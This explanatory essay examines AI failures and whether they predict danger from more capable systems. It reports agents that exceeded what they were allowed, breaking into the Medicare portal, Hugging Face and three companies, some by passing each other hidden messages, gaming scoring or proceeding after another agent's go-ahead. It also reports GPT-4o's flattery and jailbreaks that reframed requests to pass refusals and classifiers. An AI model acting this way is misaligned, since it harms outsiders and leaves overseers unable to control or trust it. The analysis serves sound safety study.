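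ChatGPT has so many users that even a small percentage of its use is a large number. In July 2025, about 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, so 1.9 per cent is about 340 million messages. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by then, so that was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare.

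None of these users needs a jailbreak, and a classifier for weapons-related requests won't flag them. Refusing them could also do harm, because some may have nobody else to turn to. The developer has to decide what a good answer would be for a service it did not set out to provide.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-backed group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to The Hacker News (2025). Some of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic later banned the accounts.

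People chose the targets and set the tasks. Copies of Claude Code then looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data, mostly with little human direction (Piscitello, *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign*, summarising the report). Underhill (2025), in *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign*, puts the model's share of the intrusion work at up to 90 per cent. Anthropic put it at 80 to 90 per cent, with people stepping in at four to six decision points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting a network to attacking it. The operators got round Claude's refusals partly by posing as security testers. They could not rely on its results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

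Several security specialists doubted the account. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, objected that the methods were all familiar and that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces other organisations would need to check whether the same group had attacked them. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else.

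Their objections mostly concern how independently the model worked and how much difference it made. Only Anthropic has the full logs, and it benefits commercially if people think its models are powerful, although admitting that spies used its product is also embarrassing. The 90 per cent figure describes how much of the work the model did, but the few decisions left to people may have mattered most. Even so, if the figure is right and human labour was what limited the group, the same number of people could attack about ten times as many organisations.

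The case was not isolated. Anthropic published another report on misuse in September 2026. A public catalogue of malicious software lists that report under 37 labels of the same kind as GTG-1002.

### A model that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model much more likely to flatter users and agree with them. Users posted examples in which it praised absurd business plans and congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

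OpenAI said it had made several changes to training at once, one of which rewarded the model when users clicked a "thumbs up" button. People tend to like agreement, and the company thought the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. As with the copied summaries in the GPT-2 experiments, the training worked but rewarded something slightly different from what the developers wanted.

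Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead. It later acknowledged that it had not made personal advice a main focus of its safety work, although far more people had begun to ask for it. A model that agrees with everything is a nuisance to a programmer but could endanger someone in a mental health crisis, and nobody knows how many people took bad advice from this one in those few days.

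### Agents that broke into real systems

GPT-4o's unwanted behaviour was in what it said. In 2026, AI agents acted on other people's computers in ways that neither the agents' developers nor anyone else had permitted.

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency, then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient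 records, personal information or passwords.

The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* describes its task as part of a capability evaluation. The damage appears to have been slight, but among the agent incidents disclosed in 2026, this is one of the hardest to excuse as a misunderstanding, because nobody had told the agent to attack anything.

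OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and reported it on 10 September, 83 days after it happened, by emailing a public tip-off mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had not noticed the breach. He has since promised a law requiring AI companies to report such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome one and acknowledged that they could currently decide whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

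The attack on Hugging Face in July did more damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had given its models very difficult hacking exercises on computers that were supposed to be sealed off. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, and then searched other companies' systems for help with the exercises.

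They ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material to a public page. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) adds that they used exposed passwords to enter accounts on four other services. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says that none of this affected its customers' data.

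The agents seem to have been trying to score well. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents had already found the right answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check their method too. OpenAI's version did not check it, so the agents gained no points by attacking Hugging Face. Some agents refused to take part. One agent paused after writing that the attack would do unauthorised harm, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead.

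Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied how the agents used their messages to carry out the attack together. OpenAI asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out most of the signs that OpenAI had missed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several, and OpenAI says one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May.

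The exercises ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the agents' actions as unsafe. The company also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, and that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software can make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. These claims are plausible, but OpenAI checked them after the event, when it knew what to look for.

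After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, the earliest in April, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The company had given the models hacking exercises against fictional targets and told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left them connected. The models had their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect Anthropic's public products.

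Three models were involved, and they behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took passwords and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In all four of its runs, its written reasoning recognised that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped piece of software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. Its reasoning had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but concluded that the surroundings were simulated.
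- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had false information about where they were. That explanation fits the research model's behaviour reasonably well and, with some reservations, Mythos 5's. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model carried on after it no longer held the false belief. Anthropic finds it encouraging that the newest model stopped, but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

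The five cases of misuse and unrequested behaviour differ in how far the public was exposed to the models concerned:

| Case | Model | Deployed or under test | Safeguards | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-4o | Deployed | On, but no test for flattery | Bad advice to an unknown number of people |
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Claude Code | Deployed | On, but attackers got round them | Break-ins at some of about 30 organisations |
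| Anthropic's test runs, from April 2026 | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | Under test | Classifiers and monitoring off, safety training kept | Break-ins at three organisations, with passwords and data exposed |
| Medicare, June 2026 | Internal OpenAI agent | Under test | Usual public safeguards missing | Non-public files read |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Under test | Reduced | Servers, passwords and private data compromised |

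The three agent incidents are therefore little evidence of how often a customer's agent would break into something. They do show that a model can harm outsiders before its developer has released it.

Other cases may have gone unreported. The two companies Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions. In September 2026, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed this publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

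### What testing before release can foresee

Developers can test for dangers they have already thought of. Before GTG-1002 came to light, Anthropic's evaluations had shown its models' hacking abilities doubling in six months. The company therefore expected criminals and spies to try to use those abilities, though it could not know who or when.

Testing is much less useful for problems the developer has not listed. Most products limit what a customer can do with them, but a chatbot accepts any text, so its users may use it for a purpose that no tester considered. A test for flattery is not difficult to write, and OpenAI could have run one before April 2025, but it would first have had to regard flattery as a serious risk.

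Even a test that checks for the right behaviour can miss a rare failure. Six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. If such runs were scattered at random, a test of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of including one. Rare failures can still happen often in a heavily used product. At the rate of messages that ChatGPT received in mid-2025, a fault that appeared once in a million messages would have appeared more than 2,500 times a day.

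Developers have to switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and it was during such tests in 2026 that agents broke into Hugging Face and the three organisations in Anthropic's review. Testing the finished product with every safeguard on shows how the model will behave for customers, but not everything it can do. Neither test shows what someone with a better technique will be able to do with the same weights a year later.

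Developers therefore have to keep learning about failures after release, or from limited use before it, as OpenAI did with its model for long tasks. But this depends on somebody noticing them. Users complained about GPT-4o in public, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within three days. No user was watching the agent that entered the Medicare portal, and OpenAI took almost two months to find out.

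## How serious is a single jailbreak?

Once somebody notices a failure, the developer has to decide how serious it is. Some jailbreaks are just embarrassing, while others could help a criminal attack a bank or a power grid. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and as a result all users of Anthropic's newest models lost access to them for almost three weeks.

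### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted organisations, which used it to defend software. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers meant to block dangerous hacking requests.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past those classifiers within days. They gave Fable batches of open-source code with known vulnerabilities and asked it to look for security problems, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Fable refused at first, but it complied when they presented the task as repairing the code. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

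Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also runs its models for customers. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June to share the result. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026), a source familiar with the company says Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable.

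On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using both models unless it obtained a licence. The order included foreign nationals living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. It let some US organisations return to Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable was available again the next day.

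### The government's reasons

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). But iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that he warned in his letter of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named a danger without giving evidence for it.

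Outside the letter, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. Another official said the government had not restricted other companies' models because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability. Nolan also relays a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but the evidence was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

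None of this establishes what the jailbreak would let an attacker do. In a letter on 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision. They also asked whether other publicly available models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Yet officials could have good reason to worry even if Amazon had extracted nothing dangerous. Fable and Mythos shared a model, and only safeguards kept the public from using its full hacking abilities. According to the technology site TechSpot, the government believed the classifiers did not guard those abilities well enough. If a simple change of wording got past the classifiers within days, a hostile intelligence service might get much further with more time. The seriousness of the Amazon result therefore depends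 on which part of the safeguards it got through.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, including many that are probably harmless. This *safety margin* allows for mistakes. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. According to CyberScoop, security workers joked on the day of Fable's release that they couldn't get the model to do basic defensive tasks.

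Anthropic distinguishes three grades of jailbreak. A *minor* jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers would have blocked only as a precaution, or sometimes one that is ambiguous. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a *universal* jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed every Fable jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor and said that nobody had found a universal one.

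Most of what Amazon obtained fits that description. A list that Anthropic published in July classifies repairing simple or already identified flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. The code that showed how to exploit a flaw is harder to classify. The same list includes developing exploits among the high-risk activities that Fable should refuse.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and saw no problem with such code. She argued that defenders need to find a flaw, fix it and test that the fix works. But testing a fix often means attempting the attack it should prevent, and a script that does this may also work against a computer without the fix.

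The three grades also combine how harmful the unlocked behaviour is with how many kinds of request the technique unlocks. Anthropic says narrow harmful jailbreaks are typically low to moderate in severity, because their narrowness limits the attacker. That is reasonable for most crimes, but someone who wants to shut down a power grid needs only one attack. Anthropic allows for this in its July proposals, which let assessors raise a rating if a narrow technique reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software.

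### What the jailbreak adds

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers almost no *marginal uplift*, meaning help beyond what they could already get from other tools. If freely available tools find eight of a program's ten flaws and a jailbroken model finds those eight and one more, the uplift is one flaw.

The company compared Fable with other models on the tasks in the Amazon report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, an attacker who didn't know about the jailbreak could still have obtained everything Amazon did.

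Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion. It was valued at more than 900 billion dollars and had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and its newest product was off the market. Its account had also changed a little. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on 12 June, mentioned only a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company's account of 30 June mentioned the exploit code.

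Several outside experts supported the company on the central point. Anthropic gave Moussouris the report, but she said it wasn't paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They wrote that other models, including Chinese ones, could reproduce the findings. Many of the signers use such models at work, so they also had something to lose from the ban, but they would gain little by exaggerating what competitors' models can do.

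The letter's organiser, Alex Stamos, is a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security start-up. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), he said that Mythos stands out when it searches a whole large program for hours and then writes a complete working attack. Amazon had not claimed to have got Fable to do this.

Other assessments were less reassuring. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described the severity as still contested on 26 June. It also cites Anthropic's own documentation for Fable, which reported that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. So even if nobody had found a universal jailbreak, experts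 had quickly made progress against the safeguards. Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days.

### The fix and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. FAR.AI's July search, conducted after this fix, found no universal jailbreak in Fable.

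The 99 per cent figure applies to one technique, and an attacker can look for another. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how large the increase is, so nobody outside the company can weigh it against the benefit.

By Anthropic's account, the fix may have brought little benefit. When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. The fix would matter much more if the government was right to fear that attackers could use the same jailbreak to access abilities that only Mythos had. Two weeks before the ban ended, Stamos suggested that the administration call a small change to the classifier a victory and lift the restrictions.

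### A common scale

The dispute was hard to settle partly because companies and governments had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four criteria, each with a score from 0 to 3:

| Criterion | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
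|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools can do | Abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target, with no way to adapt the technique | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
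| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two criteria measure severity, and the last two measure how likely people are to find and use the technique. The scores add up to a rating from low to critical, but a low score for capability gain can limit the rating whatever the other scores are. A jailbreak that everyone knows and any novice can use is therefore not rated critical if it offers nothing new. If a jailbreak scores zero, the developer should still deal with it through ordinary security practices and the platform's usual policies.

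The Amazon finding shows how much a jailbreak's seriousness depends on capability gain. Anthropic's comparison and the experts' letter suggest that the gain from what Fable actually produced was zero. But the researchers used code with known flaws, so they could not test whether the same approach would uncover flaws that no other model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and the government has not publicly shown otherwise. The published facts do not settle how much more a determined attacker could have obtained.

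The jailbreak probably scores above zero for scope, because it worked on several vulnerabilities and once led to exploit code. Nothing published suggests that it unlocked an unrelated kind of attack, such as spreading malware, so a 3 would be hard to justify. The choice between a 1 and a 2 depends on how readily it works on other code.

The evidence on how easy the method was to use is mixed. Fortune (2026) reports that Moussouris found the bypass easy and that it relied on a three-word request, but CyberScoop reports that she also described "a multistep and manual process" for turning the results into automated scripts. A novice could probably have managed the bypass, but it is less clear who could have managed the scripting, so an intermediate score for ease of use seems most likely.

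The score for discovery depends on the date. Amazon's researchers found the technique soon after release, and no published account says they needed special access or expensive equipment. Once the press printed the wording, anyone could look it up, which is the definition of a 3. Two weeks later, the new classifier blocked the technique almost every time, so knowing the wording was of little use.

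If the capability gain was zero, the overall rating would be low despite the easy wording and the publicity. If the technique could have released most of what Mythos can do, the finding might have been critical. With the scale, Lutnick and Amodei would have seen that, to find out which was true, they needed to try the technique on difficult code with flaws that other models miss. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a standing process to reproduce reported jailbreaks, try variations and test them on other companies' models.

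### What the scale leaves out

The baseline for capability gain changes over time. In its July draft of a similar scale, Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. Every vulnerability scanner now detects it, so the same output would score zero today.

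This makes sense for a company choosing which jailbreak to fix first, but it can mislead anyone who wants to know how dangerous AI has become. Suppose only one company's model can write a certain kind of attack, and a jailbreak lets users access that ability. If an unguarded open-weight model can do the same six months later, the jailbreak's score falls to zero even though more people can now launch the attack. If two companies have equally capable models with known jailbreaks, each could even use the other's jailbreak to excuse its own, because neither gives attackers anything the other doesn't. Fixing both could still take the ability away from attackers.

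The draft would rate the products of the companies that wrote it. After its dispute with the government, Anthropic proposed a very similar scale, under which the assessment ends at once if the capability gain is zero. Anthropic had defended Fable on that same point. CNAS separately proposed judging a jailbreak partly by whether it unlocks harms otherwise out of reach, so the idea is not merely self-serving. Its scale also has a separate criterion for whether a jailbreak survives a long task or only a single exchange. The greater danger is that a developer would choose the comparison models and run the tests itself, as Anthropic did in June.

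Version 1.0 is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. It covers only cyber misuse, where testers can run several models on the same code and see which ones find the flaw. For biological weapons, no safe and quick experiment would show whether an answer helped an attacker more than a textbook would.

The draft also rates the technique, not the product it is used on. Kumari's *Explained* reports that Microsoft says companies should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions. The same jailbreak that produces text from a chatbot could expose customer records if it works on an agent connected to a company's database.

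## Do today's failures show that more advanced systems will be dangerous?

A severity rating covers what one jailbreak lets people do with one model. Writers who treat jailbreaks as a warning about future systems care less about the forbidden answers than about the developer's inability to prevent them. Scott Alexander made this argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI had tried very hard to stop the chatbot from giving harmful or offensive answers, but users still got it to explain how to hotwire a car by sending the request in base64, a code that rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols.

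Alexander thought this refuted the old reassurance that AIs only do what people program them to do, since nobody had programmed ChatGPT to teach car theft. He worried less about car theft than about the leading AI companies' failure to control their products. People at those companies had admitted to him that they had no better method ready for much smarter systems that might run vital infrastructure.

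Alexander argued that correcting one bad answer after another might never be enough. He cited Redwood Research, which had trained a story-writing model to leave out violence and needed about 6,000 examples of bad output to halve the failure rate. He guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again. If every 6,000 examples halved the rate, 60,000 would cut it to about a thousandth of its original level, but no number of examples would bring it to zero.

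He did expect the method to work for a while. He wrote that OpenAI might reach the usual standard of computer security, where the Israeli intelligence service Mossad and a few obsessives can break in but everyone else uses the product as intended. That forecast fit GPT-5.5, since experts found a universal jailbreak for it but FAR.AI's ready-made attacks did not include one. It was too optimistic for Grok 4.5, which a random search could jailbreak cheaply.

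Alexander thought the method would fail once a single error could be disastrous, or once an AI was clever enough to behave well only while people were watching. Both predictions are about future systems, and nobody can infer them from a chatbot that explains how to steal a car.

### Obeying the wrong person

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope wrote that the argument from jailbreaks makes no sense "because jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method" (quoted by Sam Marks in a comment on Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*). Someone who jailbreaks a model gets it to do what he wants, so the model is still under a person's control, just as a thief who picks a car's lock can still steer the car. Byrnes, who disputes the essay, reports that Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at only 1 per cent.

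Marks disagreed with Belrose and Pope about jailbreaks. In Marks's view, the developer wanted a model that would never make a racist remark, whatever anyone typed, but a little pressure was enough to produce one, so the attacker had aligned the model with his wishes and the developer had failed to. Another commenter defended Belrose and Pope by pointing out that a person, not the AI, has to carry out the jailbreak.

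Both sides describe the event accurately. A jailbreak is direct evidence that criminals may be able to misuse a more capable model, and much weaker evidence that such a model would pursue aims of its own. Marks thinks jailbreaks work partly by exploiting drives left over from early training, such as a tendency to continue a text as a plausible web page would. If so, jailbreaks are still some evidence for the second concern, because they show that developers tried to remove those drives and only partly succeeded.

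Some people who fear extinction from AI don't rely on the argument that today's failures show more advanced systems will be dangerous. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* calls it "not an argument of the x-risk community", meaning people who worry about existential risks. That is too sweeping, since Alexander and Yampolskiy have both used it. But the danger the post itself describes is a clever AI that already wants something different from what people want, and such an AI could do harm without anyone jailbreaking it.

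### Failures that no user asked for

*AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists early signs that AI is hard to control. One example is Grok, whose instructions told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made a series of antisemitic remarks. Elon Musk, who runs the company that makes Grok, said he had tried and failed to correct it by changing those instructions. Grok's own developers could not steer it properly, so the problem was not that it obeyed an unauthorized user.

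The agents that broke into real systems in 2026 are a harder case for Belrose and Pope, because no user steered OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face or the Medicare portal. But the agents seem to have been working on tasks their developers had set, using means nobody had permitted. The incidents are therefore good evidence that models will sometimes ignore limits to finish a task. They are weaker evidence that models have lasting aims of their own, though a capable system could do great harm with or without them.

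Belrose also argued, in a comment on Byrnes's post, that developers can cut an AI's reasoning short, make it explain itself in human language, or restore it to an earlier state. OpenAI had such tools during the Hugging Face attack and could read the agents' written reasoning, but it did not use the tools in time. This supports Belrose's claim that developers have these tools, but to keep control, someone also has to notice when to use them.

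The incidents also weaken Fridman's reply, because by 2026 outsiders had lost passwords, private data and control of their servers through unintended behaviour. But this damage was tiny compared with the deaths of millions, so most of the gap that Fridman called a "big leap" remains.

The small amount of harm so far is also limited evidence about later systems. If today's models are incapable of killing millions of people, the fact that they haven't done so is not evidence that people can control later models. The number of moderate accidents is more informative, because today's models can cause those.

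### Does the damage grow with the capability?

Yampolskiy told Fridman that damage will grow in proportion to capability. But a system's abilities set only an upper limit on the damage from a failure. The expected damage also depends on how often the system fails and how many failures people stop in time.

Suppose an old model's safeguards catch half of its dangerous failures. Suppose also that a new model can do 100 times as much harm per failure, but fails a tenth as often and has safeguards that catch nine failures in ten. The new model's expected damage is then twice the old model's. If it failed only a hundredth as often, its expected damage would be a fifth of the old model's. Greater capability can therefore, but need not, outweigh a large improvement in safety.

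In the 2026 incidents, the agents did much less damage than they could have. At Hugging Face, for example, they could have done far more harm if they had tried to destroy data.

Fridman suggested that there are only so many ways to kill large numbers of people, so defenders can prepare for them. Yampolskiy replied that squirrels planning to kill humans would never think of the methods that humans have. The analogy is a good reason not to rely on a list of known dangers, but it doesn't show how often a superintelligence would fail or turn on people. If one failure could kill everyone, the chance of it ever happening would matter more than the average failure rate.

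### How much can one observation prove?

Probability theory gives a way to measure how far a failure today should change someone's mind about future AI. Take the hypothesis that developers will be unable to control systems much more capable than today's, and suppose that someone gives it a 20 per cent chance. The odds in its favour are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An observation multiplies these odds by the ratio of two probabilities:

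$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{observation if uncontrollable})}{P(\text{observation if controllable})}$$

Suppose a jailbreak of a current model is 99 per cent likely if advanced AI will be uncontrollable, and 90 per cent likely if it will be controllable. The ratio is 1.1, so the odds rise to 0.275, which is a probability of about 22 per cent. The jailbreak changes little because nearly everyone should have expected it. For an unauthorised action, such as breaking into a website that nobody told the agent to attack, suppose that the ratio is 3:

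| Observation | Probability if uncontrollable | Probability if controllable | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody jailbreaks a current model | 99% | 90% | 22% |
| Nobody manages to jailbreak it | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| A model takes an unauthorised action | Three times as high as if controllable | | 43% |

All these numbers are illustrative, and people would dispute most of them. Belrose and Pope would probably start much lower than 20 per cent, and Yampolskiy much higher. Someone who started at 1 per cent would reach only 3 per cent after the unauthorised action, and someone who started at 99 per cent would reach 99.7, so they would remain almost as far apart as before.

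Alexander might object that the 90 per cent is too high, because companies that will be able to control a superintelligence should already be able to control a chatbot. If a jailbreak were only 30 per cent likely in that case, it would raise the 20 per cent to 45. Belrose and Pope would presumably give a jailbreak the same probability in both cases, which would leave the figure at 20.

The factor of 3 is disputable because the agent incidents happened during tests with reduced safeguards. Someone who thinks such accidents could easily happen on the way to controllable AI might use 1.5, which gives 27 per cent. Someone more troubled that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and carried on might use 6, which gives 60 per cent.

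Applying the factor again for every new case would also be a mistake. Jailbreaks are not independent evidence, because a model that complies with one disguised request is likely to comply with similar ones. If they were independent, ten jailbreaks, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would raise a probability of 20 per cent to 39 per cent. Several agent incidents also shared causes, such as weak monitoring and models that tried too hard to complete a test. An incident with a different cause, or one in a product with all its safeguards on, would be better evidence than another of the same kind.

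### Do flaws disappear as skill grows?

One reason for optimism is that today's models may fail because they are not yet clever enough. The board game Go is a good test of this, because computer programs have been far better at it than any human for years. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player who completely surrounds a group of the opponent's stones captures it.

In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues published an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to guide a search through possible moves, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. At 4,096 visits a move, KataGo plays better than any human, yet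 the adversary won 97.3 per cent of games, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs easily beat the adversary. *ResTNet* (2024) explains that the adversary lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones while surrounding the ring from outside. Human players easily recognise this pattern, but KataGo misjudged it. The same attack worked on several other superhuman Go programs, so the failure is hard to attribute to one programmer's mistake.

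Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developer had already used the first, starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions containing such rings. For the second, the researchers trained the program and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the usual type was to blame.

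Each defence could stop attacks it had prepared for, and none stopped every new one:

| Defence | New attack | Visits by the defended program | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | Tricks the program into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, May 2024 version | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring, by an adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
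| The same | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| The same | A ring with a small group inside, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | A ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and more searching also helped in some cases. According to *Beyond the Board*, one ring attack won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 program at 4,096 visits but only 27 per cent at 65,536. Still, the attackers usually needed far less computing power than the defenders had used. The trick with the two stones took 6 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

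Most of the new attacks were also variations on the old ring. KataGo's developer says in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the long ring and the attack on the transformer exploit the same weakness. People find it about equally easy to defend against each variation. The defended programs had evidently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general principle.

Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program practises only against itself and may never explore such positions. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested methods of this kind in a fighting game. The methods made the programs harder to exploit, but a newly trained attacker still learned to beat each one more than half the time. People could also beat them fairly consistently by defending and landing well-timed low kicks.

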